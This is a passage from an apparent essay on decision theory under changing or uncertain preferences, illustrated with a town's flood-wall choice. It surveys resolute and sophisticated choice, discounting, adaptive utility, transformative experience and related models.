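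| Small wall, kept | 0.716 | 0.688 |

A naive town builds the small wall because 0.716 is the highest figure in today's column. Ten years later the council compares 0.758 for extending the wall with 0.688 for leaving it alone, and extends it. The result is worse than the large wall by both today's weight and the later one. This is a strong objection to naive planning because it holds whichever weight one thinks should count.

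A sophisticated town foresees that it would later extend a small wall, so it drops "small wall, kept" from the list. Of the remaining plans, the large wall scores 0.656 and the extended small wall 0.606, so the town builds the large wall. It uses backward induction, but solves each choice with the utility function it will have at that point. A resolute town builds the small wall and does not extend it, which is the best plan by today's weight and the worst by the later weight.

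The sophisticated town's decision depends on how far its priorities will move and how sure it is that they will. The later council will extend a small wall only if its weight on protection is above about 0.72. Judged by today's weight, the small wall is worth 0.606 if the later weight rises to 0.8 and 0.716 if it stays at 0.6. If these are the only two possibilities, the large wall is better only when the chance of a rise is above about 55 per cent.

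If extending the small wall cost more than 0.12 instead of 0.05, the later council would leave it alone, and a sophisticated town could safely build it. Today's council could raise the cost that far by selling the land beside the wall or signing a conservation agreement with a heavy exit fee. It would then get the plan it prefers. This precommitment is 0.06 better than the large wall by today's weight, but 0.12 worse by the later weight.

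An extra option, like extra information, cannot harm someone whose utility function is fixed. But the option to extend harms the town, judged by its current priorities, because a council with different priorities will decide whether to use it.

### Why a later council would keep to the plan

A resolute town needs its later council to act against that council's own priorities. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book and described it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, asks why the later selves should cooperate. Sophisticated choice is the game-theoretic recommendation because it doesn't rely on promises that a later self would want to break. Jaffray answers that successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which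 should make cooperation easier than it is between strangers.

His main example shows the benefit of cooperation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one third, than on black. Suppose a woman with this preference can either take a ticket now or wait for a fair coin toss and then choose a bet. The ticket pays one cent for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of the $100 is exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow. If she waits and the coin lands heads, she can choose a bet that pays $100 on red, or one that pays $100 on black plus two cents for certain. If it lands tails, the second bet pays on yellow instead of black.

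If she waits, and bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, she will get one cent more than the ticket pays, whatever happens. But she foresees that once the coin has landed, she will dislike the unknown proportions and bet on red instead, forgoing the two cents. Waiting is therefore worth slightly less to her than the ticket, so she takes the ticket. Her sophisticated choice has cost her a guaranteed cent, although her taste for money and her dislike of unknown odds have not changed.

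Jaffray traces the loss to the decision maker's preferences being separable but not dynamically consistent. Separable means that what she does at a later point depends only on what can still happen from there. Expected utility with Bayesian updating and a fixed utility function is both separable and dynamically consistent. A resolute decision maker gains consistency by giving up separability, since she looks back at her plan before she acts, which Hammond's consequentialism forbids.

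Even modest cooperation between the selves helps. In one of Jaffray's schemes, each self promises only to choose moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, where a plan is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. This promise protects the decision maker from paying to return to a position she has already left, and from paying to avoid information. The selves' moves can still combine into a dominated plan, so Jaffray goes on to procedures that demand more obedience.

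The case for sticking to a plan is weaker for the town than for the woman with the urn. Her resolute plan leaves her better off than the ticket in every case, so her earlier and later selves all have a reason to prefer it. For the town, keeping the small wall is better than building the large one when judged by today's weight but much worse when judged by the later weight, so the later council would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return.

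### When the passage of time changes a ranking

Priorities can also shift predictably just because a date gets closer. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for instance by repeatedly putting off a task until the next day.

Strotz considers a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over her life. She multiplies the utility of consumption at each date by a discount factor that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz distinguishes this from caring about the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason applies equally all year. If she cares more about the champagne because it is only a week away, she gives it more weight than she did in the spring.

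Strotz then asked which discount factors would let her keep to her original plan. Her best plan equalises the discounted value of a little extra consumption at every date, so the split between any two dates depends on the ratio of their discount factors. As time passes, both dates come closer. She will keep to the plan only if the ratio stays the same, and this has to hold for every pair of dates. Only one family of formulas meets the condition:

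discount factor after a delay of *t* = *k*ᵗ, for some constant *k*.

In Strotz's example, a person who discounts exponentially, deciding in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958, makes the same division she would make in 1957.

The main alternative to exponential discounting is hyperbolic discounting, for which Houlding gives the formula 1/(1 + *t*)^γ, with γ above zero. With γ = 1 and *t* in years, a reward of 100 available now is valued at 100, and a reward of 150 available in a year is valued at 75, so a decision maker takes the first. If both rewards are ten years further off, the values are about 9.1 and 12.5, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the ten years have passed, she will change her mind and take the smaller one. With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values is the same at both times, so her preference would not change.

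Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments in which people choose the earlier of two rewards when it is immediate but the later one when both are delayed. Their model of self-control accounts for this switch with dynamically consistent preferences, so the switch alone doesn't prove that a person's utility function has changed.

To use discounting, an analyst needs only one number, *k* or γ, besides the person's utilities for a single period. The analyst could get it by asking her how large a reward next year would be as good as a given reward today, and could tell the two formulas apart by repeating the question for several delays. The person must also accept some strong conditions. Houlding regards one of them as the most controversial in the decision analyst Richard Meyer's derivation of exponential discounting. Under this condition, her trade-off between two neighbouring periods does not depend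 on what she gets in any other period. Someone who would accept a lean year after a good one, but not after another lean one, violates it.

Some philosophers reject discounting a benefit merely because it comes later. Houlding quotes Frank Ramsey, who called the practice "ethically indefensible", and John Rawls, who denied that a difference in time is in itself a reason to care less. Their objection does not rule out discounting a benefit because it may never arrive.

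A constant discount rate would not help the town. Strotz's result assumes that only the distance to each date changes over time, but the later council will weigh protection against habitat differently. The town in the table already has a constant discount rate of zero, and its naive plan still fails.

### Planning with a forecast of opinion

Decision analysts have proposed several ways to include changing priorities in their calculations. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, imagined a committee that reviews a policy in every period. In his example, people judged American energy policy by different criteria in 1973 than in 1953, with much more concern for the environment. Nobody in 1953 could have predicted the size of this shift, but Witsenhausen argued that the planners should have allowed for the possibility.

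He thought most committees follow a procedure he called assumed permanence. At each meeting they treat their current preferences as final, choose the best policy for the whole future, and carry out its first step. At the next meeting they start again with whatever preferences they then have. Assumed permanence is another name for naive planning. It is very practical because the analyst asks only about present preferences and nobody has to forecast later ones. But a committee may commit itself early to something that is hard to reverse.

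Witsenhausen noticed that experienced decision-makers sometimes reject the "optimal" policy for one that scores lower but is easier to adjust. He read this as an intuitive recognition that their preferences might change. For the town, a small wall that can be extended is worth 0.758 under the later weight, compared with 0.688 for one that cannot. Under today's weight, the option to extend lowers the small wall's value, so whether flexibility is a benefit depends on which weight is used to evaluate it.

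His alternative is a hindsight criterion, under which the committee chooses the policy it expects to rate highest at the end. The town would then build the large wall, which scores highest, at 0.808. A sophisticated town also builds the large wall, but does so to avoid the cost of an extension it doesn't want. If extension were impossible, the sophisticated town would build the small wall, while a town using the hindsight criterion would still build the large one.

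Witsenhausen acknowledged that hindsight makes sense only if there is a right answer that the committee sees more clearly with experience. He thought historians would accept this at best as a slight trend among vast fluctuations. As a compromise, he suggested looking a limited distance ahead, perhaps to the next election. Either version requires a model of how opinion will change, and he considered supplying one to be outside his own field of control theory.

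White (1984), in *Sequential Decision Making under Uncertain Future Preferences*, assumes less about how priorities will change. The weights may change between decisions, but only within stated limits, and White examined what happens if they change in the decision-maker's favour, against her, or at random. Suppose the town's later weight could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and the town scores each wall using the weight that applies at the time.

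| How the weight moves | Large wall | Small wall, with the option to extend | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the town's favour | 0.808 | 0.758 | Large |
| Against the town | 0.656 | 0.699 | Small |
| At random, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chances | 0.732 | 0.737 | Small |

Stating a range of weights is easier for the person questioned than making a forecast, though the random version also needs probabilities. But the favourable and unfavourable cases lead to opposite recommendations here, so a range alone doesn't determine what to choose. All three rows also compare utilities calculated with different weights, as if a utility of 0.7 meant the same under each set. Witsenhausen had warned that such comparisons have no general meaning.

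With history-dependent utility, the analyst uses a single, unchanging function in which the value of later outcomes depends on earlier ones. For example, the town could give protection a weight of 0.6 after a decade without a flood and 0.8 after a decade with one. If today's council already agrees that protection should count for more after a flood, its preferences over whole histories stay constant and it has no reason to abandon its plan. The method can't represent a change that today's council would reject, such as a shift in taste that the council considers a mistake.

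The number of questions grows quickly. If the weight could depend on whether a flood happened in each of ten years, the analyst would have to ask about 1,024 histories. Houlding describes how Meyer reduced the number of questions with state descriptors, which summarize the past using facts such as the number of years since the last flood. Samuel Bodily and Chelsea White later gave axioms for a case where an investor's attitude to future spending depends on her current wealth and past consumption. David Bell's version, the most general, allows every kind of dependence between periods, but Houlding notes that it needs a great many trade-off parameters that are hard to interpret. Meyer also let outside events shift the utility function at random, which requires the analyst to supply probabilities for those events too.

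A simpler approach is to wait for priorities to change and then respond gradually. Kiss, Fonteix and colleagues (2024), in *Comment un décideur peut-il prendre en compte l'évolution de ses préférences*, used data from a Munster cheese maker and supposed that the firm wanted to win over customers who dislike strong flavours. Moving most of the weight from smell and taste to appearance and texture swapped the top two of five sample cheeses. To avoid a sudden change on the production line, they recalculated each score in rounds, as a mixture of its old and new values. The new favourite takes the lead after five rounds if the new value has a share of 0.1 in each round, and after one round if the share is 0.5. Their method ranks options by pairwise comparison rather than by expected utility. It also assumes that current priorities will last, so it makes a change of plan more gradual but doesn't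 prepare for it in advance.

### Whose utilities should count

Under both of the town's weights, extending a small wall is worse than building the large one at the start. But the best plan depends on which weight is used, and none of the formal methods can identify a single best plan without favouring one weight. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of conflict within a single person. In their survey *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) use the example of Anne, who wants to keep travelling but expects that if she had a child, she would prefer to have settled down.

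One answer, held by Yoaav Isaacs, is that Anne should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and utilities, even if this prevents her future self from getting what she will want. A defender can say that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, and that an end Anne has not yet adopted is not hers. He can add that a person who cares about her future self already includes that self's wishes in her present preferences, so counting them separately would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people are sometimes in real conflict with their future selves. A man who despises the idea of retiring to go fishing might save less to stop his older self from doing it, and his present preferences would then give no weight to the older man's wishes.

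Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that Anne ask which preferences she would prefer to have. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and it seems natural to side with the second wish. But Anne's preferences about her preferences may also change once she is a mother, which raises the same question about them.

In a 2019 book, Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give an example in which Anne's past self has a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. Her past and future selves rate settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self rates settling down at 1 and travelling at 2. Travelling averages 1.6 and settling down 1.4, so she travels. If a second possible future self rates settling down at 5, and the two future selves split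 the 0.3 equally, settling down averages 1.85 and becomes the better choice.

For the town, averaging the two utility functions is equivalent to averaging the weights. Equal shares give protection a weight of 0.7, which is high enough for the large wall to rank above a small wall that is never enlarged.

The main objection, which Isaacs has pressed, is that the average depends on arbitrary units. The large wall trails the small one, if kept, by 0.06 on today's scale and leads it by 0.12 on the later scale. With a share of 0.6 for today and 0.4 for later, the large wall leads by 0.012 on average. Halving every number on the later scale changes none of the later council's preferences, but the large wall then trails by 0.012. Pettigrew replies that comparing the utilities of one person's selves is easier than comparing those of different people, because the selves resemble one another and a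 later self has a good deal of insight into the minds of earlier ones. This reply is less helpful for a town, because its later council may consist of people who weren't living there when the wall went up.

Deciding how much weight to give each self is a further difficulty. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one through shared memories, shared values and sacrifices made by earlier selves. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that such reasons will determine the weights precisely enough to guide a choice, and they worry that appealing to them brings moral judgements into a theory of instrumental rationality. They still find the approach more promising than relying on present or higher-order preferences.

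Averaging doesn't guarantee that a planner will keep to her plan, either. Suppose each council gives a share of 0.7 to its own priorities and 0.3 to the other council's. Today's council then puts a combined weight of 0.66 on protection and slightly prefers the small wall. The later council's combined weight is 0.74, which is high enough for it to extend the wall. Unless today's council foresees this, the town again pays to build twice.

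Strohmaier and Messerli's survey starts from the contested assumption that preferences are mental states that cause choices. Many economists instead treat preferences as shorthand for the choices themselves, and on their view there may be no fact about what Anne really wants beyond what she chooses. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that people explain their choices by their preferences, which would be impossible if preferences only redescribed those choices. A town has no mind, so its weights must come from a vote or poll of its residents, and a change in the weights may mean only that different people answered.

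### Experiences that nobody can preview

All these proposals assume that the planner can say something about her later utilities, but L. A. Paul argues that in some of the most important choices she can't. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person's core preferences and she can learn what it is like only by having it. Her best-known example is becoming a parent, and others include going to war and receiving a cochlear implant. To compare having a child with not having one, Anne would need to know how good each life would be for her to live. Paul thinks Anne would normally find this out by imagining herself in each life, but that her imagination fails here. Anne then lacks one of the utilities she needs to calculate expected utility.

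Paul's own solution is for Anne to ask instead how much she values discovering what parenthood is like and who she would become, whatever it turns out to be like. Paul calls this the revelatory value of the choice. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this solution conflicts with Paul's view that an authentic choice requires a person to imagine the outcomes from the inside, because a choice based on revelatory value is made without imagining them.

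Other critics doubt that the gap exists, since Anne can ask parents. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an estimate that about a fifth of parents regret having children, which suggests that Anne probably would not regret it, unless she has reason to think she is unusual. Paul replies that Anne cannot learn from such coarse statistics how she in particular would find parenthood. In a comparison by Mathony and Messerli, however, people mispredicted their future happiness at the same rate whether or not the experience was transformative. If predicted happiness is a fair measure of what Paul means by imagining an outcome, parenthood is no harder to foresee than many ordinary events.

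Anne may also be able to decide without knowing what the experience of having a child would be like for her. Reuter and Messerli score such choices on several criteria and leave the unknown one blank. Suppose her partner's wishes have a weight of 0.4 and fully favour a child, money has a weight of 0.35 split equally between the options, and the experience itself has a weight of 0.25. On the known criteria, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, the score for not having one would rise only to 0.425. The known criteria settle the choice when the lead on them, here 0.4, is greater than the weight of the unknown one.

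Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would weight such criteria, and found that the experience usually counted for too little to block a decision. Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett replied that people give it a low weight because it is hard to judge, not because it matters little to them. Strohmaier and Messerli grant that this bias may affect the weights, but question whether it is always irrational. Parents and people without children gave similar weights, which is some evidence that parenthood doesn't change them. But these were different people, so the comparison can't show whether any one person's weights changed when she had a child.

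Pettigrew responds to Paul's challenge by treating Anne's unknown utility as another uncertain quantity. If 40 per cent of parents who were once like her would assign having a child a utility of 2, and the rest would assign it 4, she can use the average, 3.2. The parents' utilities must all be on the same scale as hers, so Isaacs's objection about units applies here too.

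## Learning one's own utility function

Pettigrew has Anne estimate her unknown utility from other people's reports. For less drastic choices, she could also learn her utility by trying an option. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s into a theory they called adaptive utility. *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) starts from the premise that decision theory has no rule for revising utilities.

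Houlding examined the foundations of adaptive utility and extended the theory from two decisions to any number. Houlding gives the test drive as an everyday example. A buyer who already knew how much she would enjoy a car would have little reason to drive it first, except to check facts such as how well it brakes. Adaptive utility deals with the doubt that remains when she knows all the facts about the car but still doesn't know how much she wants it.

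### A prior over utility functions

The decision-maker lists the utility functions that might be hers and labels each one with a value of a parameter θ, which Houlding calls her state of mind. She then gives each value a probability. Her adaptive utility for an outcome *r* is the average

au(*r*) = Σ P(θ) × u(*r* | θ), summed over the values of θ.

The true θ, which determines what the decision maker really likes, stays the same throughout, and she cannot choose it. After each experience, she updates her probabilities for θ by Bayes's theorem, and her adaptive utility changes as a result.

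A person may not learn her utility function from one experience. If she dislikes her first banana, she may wonder whether it was under-ripe. Cyert and DeGroot suggested that a person might notice only whether an outcome was better or worse than she had expected. She can still update on that reaction, provided she can say how likely each reaction would be under each value of θ.

In medicine, Chajewska (2000) treats a patient's utility function as a draw from a known distribution. An analyst can estimate this prior from databases of other patients' answers. For a person with very little information, Houlding suggests using the outcomes she already knows. If she can place ten fruits on a utility scale from 0 to 1, an eleventh is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven intervals that the ten values create. *Nonparametric predictive utility inference* (Houlding and Coolen, 2012) develops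 this approach. It yields a range of expected utilities instead of one figure, so it may not identify a single best option.

Planning still uses backward induction, but on a larger tree, because each branch must include what the decision maker has learned about her own preferences as well as what has happened. Houlding considered the amount of computation the greatest obstacle to using the theory and kept his reliability examples to three decisions. *A conjugate class of utility functions for sequential decision problems* (Houlding, Coolen and Bolger, 2015) later described a family of utility functions that keeps the calculations simple.

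### When it pays to try the unfamiliar

Houlding's main example is a woman who buys either an apple or a banana for lunch. She knows apples well, and each gives her a utility of 1. She has never eaten a banana, which will give her a utility of either 0 or 2, and she puts the probability of 0 at *p*. She will learn which it is by eating one banana.

If she buys lunch only once, the banana has an expected utility of 2 × (1 − *p*), so she should buy it if *p* is below 0.5. Ordinary expected utility leads to the same choice if she replaces the unknown utility with its average. This is true of any single choice, because she has no later decision in which to use what she learns.

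Now suppose she buys lunch on *n* days. Apples every day give a total of *n*. If she starts with a banana, then with probability *p* she gets 0 that day and goes back to apples for the other *n* − 1 days. Otherwise she eats bananas throughout and gets 2*n*. The expected total is *p*(*n* − 1) + 2*n*(1 − *p*), which is greater than *n* when

*p* < *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

If she is 80 per cent sure that she won't like bananas, the two plans are equally good over four days, but over five days she should try one. Over ten days she should try one unless she is more than about 91 per cent sure. If she is going to try a banana, she should do it on the first day, when she has the most lunches left in which to use what she learns.

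Houlding divides the value of such a choice into the enjoyment it brings and the value of what it teaches. With *p* at 0.8 and ten days to go, the expected enjoyment from the first banana is 0.4. The information adds 1.8, since there is a 0.2 chance of gaining 1 on each of the nine remaining days. The total is 2.2, compared with 1 for the apple. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploratory consumption as an investment whose return is information.

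One of Houlding's reliability examples applies the idea to a machine that is out of order half the time. Its owner can replace it with a perfect one at any of three decision points. Replacing it lowers her utility by 1.5 at the first, 1.0 at the second and 0.5 at the third. Each period with the old machine lowers her utility by (½)^θ, where θ lies between 0.5 and 2, so the loss is between 0.25 and about 0.71, and her average estimate of it is about 0.51. If she could learn nothing more, she should replace the machine at once for a total utility of −1.5, because every other plan has a slightly lower expected utility.

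But if she keeps it for one period, she will learn whether the breakdowns bother her more or less than she expected. If they bother her less, she keeps the machine throughout, with an expected total of −1.23. If they bother her more, she replaces it at the second decision point, with an expected total of −1.61. The two reactions are about equally likely, so keeping the machine at first is worth −1.42. This advantage of 0.08 also depends on the falling price. If a new machine always cost 1.5, she should buy one immediately.

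Houlding cites one study of real purchases, in which Erdem and Keane analysed three years of liquid detergent purchases by American households. A model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them described the purchases slightly better than one in which they consider only the immediate benefit. However, the shoppers in the model learn how well each detergent works. They already know how much they care about clean clothes, so the study isn't evidence that people learn their own utility functions.

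### A town that is unsure of its weight

Suppose the town with the flood wall doesn't know how much its residents care about protection. It thinks the right weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8 and expects to learn which after another ten years beside the river. The probability of rising flood risk is still 0.4, and extending a small wall still lowers utility by 0.05.

| Plan | Utility if the weight is 0.5 | Utility if the weight is 0.8 | Average |
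|---|---|---|---|
| Large wall | 0.580 | 0.808 | 0.694 |
| Small wall, kept | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.709 |
| Small wall, extended only if the weight is 0.8 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.744 |

If the town could never revise its decision, it should build the small wall, which has a value of 0.709 compared with 0.694 for the alternative. The option to extend the small wall raises its value by 0.035 to 0.744, after accounting for the penalty for extending. Without that penalty, the value would be 0.769.

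Cyert and DeGroot claimed that the prospect of learning about one's utility can change the first decision even if one will learn the same thing whatever one does. Houlding thinks they were mistaken, and that a decision-maker should then choose as though she would learn nothing. He is right about fruit, because the shop will sell apples and bananas tomorrow whatever the shopper buys today. But a first decision can also limit later options, as it does for the town. The residents would learn the same thing with either wall, but they could act on it only if they had built the small one, which can be extended. If the chance of the 0.8 weight were 60 per cent, a town that expected to learn nothing would build the large wall, which has an expected utility of 0.717, against 0.705 for the small one. A town that expected to learn its weight would build the small wall and extend it if necessary, for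 an expected utility of 0.747.

### Facts, priorities and trial aversion

Information may be less useful to a person who doesn't know what she wants. In another of Houlding's examples, two options lead to opposite outcomes, and she doesn't know which leads to which. She assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome she prefers and 0 to the other. Finding out where each option leads raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1 if she knows which outcome she prefers, but leaves it at 0.5 if she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either.

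Houlding shows that this pattern does not always hold. Suppose instead that she either likes the two outcomes equally, at 1 each, or values one at 2 and the other at 0. The discovery is then worth 1 minus the probability that she likes them equally. As that probability rises from one half towards certainty, she becomes surer of her preferences and the discovery becomes less valuable to her.

The town's gauge readings likewise have some value at the average weight of 0.65, but none to a town that knows its weight is 0.5 or knows it is 0.8, because in either case the readings would not change which wall it builds.

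Houlding also proposed trial aversion, which *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) describes as reluctance to choose something when one is very uncertain how much utility it will bring. It differs from ordinary risk aversion because the outcome may be certain, as when the woman buys a banana and is sure to get one. Suppose the apple's utility is 1 and θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, where 2 means that she likes both fruits equally. If the banana's utility is θ − 1, it averages 1, the same as the apple's. If it is ln(θ/2) + 1, it averages only 0.9, and she should buy the apple. If it is e^θ − e² + 1, it averages 3.7, and she should buy the banana.

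In general, a person is trial averse towards an outcome if its utility at the average θ is higher than its average utility over all values of θ. This definition depends on how the analyst numbers the states of mind. Relabelling 1, 2 and 3 as 0.31, 1 and 1.41, the banana's utilities under the logarithmic formula, would make the same woman trial neutral, although her choice would not change. The concept therefore describes her attitude only if the values of θ have a meaning of their own.

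Houlding thinks trial aversion helps explain free samples and loyalty to familiar brands, and suggests it may increase with age. He offers these as hypotheses and gives no data on age.

### The need for a common scale

All these averages add utilities from different functions, so Isaacs's objection about arbitrary units applies to them too. If the town halves every number in the 0.5 column, the large wall averages 0.549 and the permanent small wall 0.527, so the large wall now has the higher average. Halving one function has the same effect as lowering its probability from one half to one third, which raises the average weight from 0.65 to 0.70, above the two-thirds threshold for the large wall. Karni's objection to Savage also applies, because no choice between walls could show whether the town thinks the 0.5 weight unlikely or merely cares less about what happens in that case.

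The option to extend makes the scale less important. The extendable small wall is still the best plan after the halving, at 0.562, and stays the best until the 0.5 column is reduced to a third of its original size. If extension carried no penalty, no rescaling could make another plan better, because the extendable wall would be at least as good as every other plan under both weights.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) met the same problem when studying software that must act for a user whose utility function is known only roughly. He calls the average across utility functions "expected expected utility" and warns that the resulting decisions depend on how each function is represented. As Houlding explains, Boutilier's solution requires every possible function to have the same best and worst outcomes. The best outcome then receives one value in all the functions, and the worst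 outcome receives another. Boutilier calls this condition extremum equivalence.

The town can meet this condition if its wider set of outcomes includes one that is best for both protection and habitat and one that is worst for both. Those outcomes then have utilities of 1 and 0 under every weight, which produces the figures in the table. But the town has to assume that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally under either weight. If it instead set the better of the two permanent walls at 1 and the worse at 0 under each weight, the walls would tie.

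Houlding considers Boutilier's condition too strong, since someone unsure whether she prefers apples or bananas has no single best fruit. He replaces it with a more general way to construct commensurable utilities, which are utility functions on a common scale. The decision-maker considers pairs of an outcome and a state of mind in which she might receive it. She gives the best pair a utility of 1 and the worst 0. For every other state of mind, she takes the best outcome and judges what chance of getting the best pair, and otherwise the worst pair, would be just as good. She does the same for the worst outcome. These two judgments fix the scale of that state's utility function.

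In Houlding's example, a patient scores treatments from 0 to 1 for speed of recovery, *t*, and for freedom from side effects, *s*. She may turn out to care only about speed, with utility *t*, or to care equally about both, with utility 0.5*t* + 0.5*s*. The best and worst pairs both belong to the state in which only speed matters. Suppose she judges a perfect treatment in the other state to be worth a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and the worst treatment in that state to be worth a 0.2 chance. The second function then becomes 0.5 × (0.5*t* + 0.5*s*) + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 as the two constants, but his equations give 0.5 and 0.2.)

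Houlding then argues that expected adaptive utility follows from applying Anscombe and Aumann's axioms twice, first to ordinary outcomes and then to lotteries whose prizes are utility values. The argument is sound if the patient can rank every pair. But nobody can offer her a lottery over what she will turn out to care about, so she can never test her answers with a real choice. Houlding acknowledges this difficulty, and also concedes that if she could rank all the pairs directly, there would be much less reason to treat her preferences as unknown. The construction defines what a common scale means, and she can use it if she has firm views about such comparisons. It can't show that the 0.7 is right, and a town whose residents disagree about that number would still have no agreed scale.

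### Tesfatsion's rule for updating utility

Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed a different way to learn from experience. Her rule is for people who face the same decision repeatedly and find utilities easier to assess than probabilities. After each period, the decision-maker gives every policy a new score:

new score = old score + the utility the policy would have had in the circumstances that occurred.

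Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which has the same form as Bayes's theorem. Multiplying all the new scores by a positive constant doesn't change their ranking.

Tesfatsion's example is a trader who regularly orders perishable stock. Suppose she expects a profit of 30 from a small order and 28 from a large one, so she starts with the small order. Demand turns out to be high, and she earns 30 but works out that a large order would have earned 45. Adding these profits to her initial expectations gives scores of 60 for the small order and 73 for the large one, so she places the large order next time, without having revised her probability of high demand.

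Tesfatsion proves that these choices eventually do almost as well as those that maximize fully updated expected utility, provided that circumstances do not depend on the policy, the utilities settle down over time, and the probabilities that a full analysis would use approach the observed frequencies. If the trader's own orders affected demand, the rule could make her switch between policies indefinitely.

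Despite its name, the rule requires the trader to supply a utility function for every period, and she learns only which policy serves it. Tesfatsion lets the utility function differ between periods, but the score adds the old utilities to the new ones. A town that scored its walls with a protection weight of 0.5 for nine years and 0.8 in the tenth would be using an average weight of only 0.53. The utilities also need a common scale across periods. Rescaling them all in the same way leaves the choice unchanged, but rescaling only one period's utilities may change it, so Tesfatsion tells users to fix the zero point and the unit at the start.

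### What an observer can infer from choices

An outside observer has the harder task of telling changes in taste from changes in belief. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) models someone who maximises expected utility at every date while her beliefs and tastes vary at random. She knows the probabilities of these changes, but the observer does not. The observer records what happens after each choice and how often she chooses each option from each menu, given her earlier choices.

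Records of how choices turn out can expose mistaken beliefs. Duraj gives the example of an employer who hires applicants with one characteristic more often than applicants with another, although both groups succeed at the job half the time. The gap in hiring rates could mean that the employer wrongly thinks the favoured applicants are more likely to succeed, or that he values their success more than the same success by others. Duraj proves that an observer who also knows how the work turns out, and who sees choices from a sufficiently wide variety of sets of options, can recover both the employer's beliefs and his tastes.

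Duraj then distinguishes two versions of the model. Under evolving SEU, a person's tastes may really change. She foresees this and values each present option partly by how well the choices it leaves open will suit her later tastes. Gradual learning is the special case in which her taste is fixed but unknown to her, like the banana eater's. An observer can't tell the two versions apart with data from a single period. With data from several periods, an observer can tell when a gradual learner has finished learning her taste and which of two people is learning faster. For example, a student might settle on the career she wants halfway through university but still be unsure what job she will get.

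These results assume that the observer knows the long-run frequency of every choice, either from one person who chooses repeatedly or from a large population in similar situations, but a town that builds one wall provides only one observation.

### Discovering a priority or acquiring a new one

The difference between learning and change affects what the town should build. Suppose its council uses a weight of 0.65 today and expects the later weight to be 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. If the later weight will reveal what residents wanted all along, the extendable small wall is worth 0.744 and the council should build it. Suppose instead that residents' priorities will change, and the council judges every outcome by today's weight, as Isaacs recommends. The small wall is worth 0.709 if the later council keeps it as it is and 0.644 if the later council extends it, for an average of 0.677.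 The large wall is worth 0.694, so the council should build the large wall. The costs, the probabilities and the later council's behaviour are the same in both cases.

Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, gives a condition that anyone learning a fixed utility function must satisfy. Her estimate of an outcome's utility today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later:

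E[later estimate of u(*z*) | what she knows now] = present estimate of u(*z*).

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Goldstein's result for beliefs has the same form. A town that uses a weight of 0.6 and confidently expects to use 0.8 in ten years violates the condition, so the change it expects can't be learning. A town that uses 0.65 and expects 0.5 or 0.8 with equal chances satisfies it, if both possible future utility functions are on the original scale. If the 0.5 function is halved, today's weight would have to be 0.70. Satisfying the condition is weaker evidence than violating it, because tastes that really change can also satisfy it if they are equally likely to move either way.

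Fashion is a disputed case. Cyert and DeGroot argued that fads come and go as consumers learn whether they like new products. Houlding considers it more likely that their tastes themselves change. Pramanik's model allows for one way this might happen, because people's preferences respond to what public behaviour reveals about preferences. In his example, investors repeatedly choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Their trading reveals the mood of the market, which affects how much they want the risky asset and therefore how they trade next.

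In the standard alternative, called dynamic random utility, preferences may vary over time, but past choices only reveal them and never alter them. Pramanik proves that no such model can reproduce choices that show feedback from public behaviour, as he defines it. Choice data could therefore, in principle, reveal that behaviour is reshaping preferences. Even if the data showed no such feedback, preferences might still be changing for other reasons. Pramanik's "preference state" can also include an investor's expected returns and private information about the market. An investor who buys because others are buying may have acquired a taste for risk, or may have concluded that they know something she doesn't.

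## When the model leaves out what later happens

So far, the town with the flood wall has had a complete list of possibilities: two levels of flood risk, two walls and a few possible weights on protection. It could plan for a new weight, or learn the right one, because that weight was on the list. Real towns also face developments that nobody listed. Inspectors find a crack in a dam upstream, an engineer invents a removable barrier, or residents start to care about something that no one had thought to score. Backward induction evaluates only the branches in the decision tree, so the resulting plan doesn't cover these developments.

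### Four trees for one voyage

Hammond illustrates the problem with four decision trees of the voyage past the Sirens, each larger than the last. The first has two branches, a slow detour and a quick route past the island. A sailor who takes the quick route has calculated correctly from this tree, but it omits the possibility that he will hear the singing, stay and die.

A warning from the sorceress Circe adds that branch and makes the detour the best plan. Her advice to plug the crew's ears with wax then makes the quick route safe, and her idea of tying Odysseus to the mast lets him hear the song as well. Each addition changes the best plan by adding actions or outcomes that the previous tree lacked.

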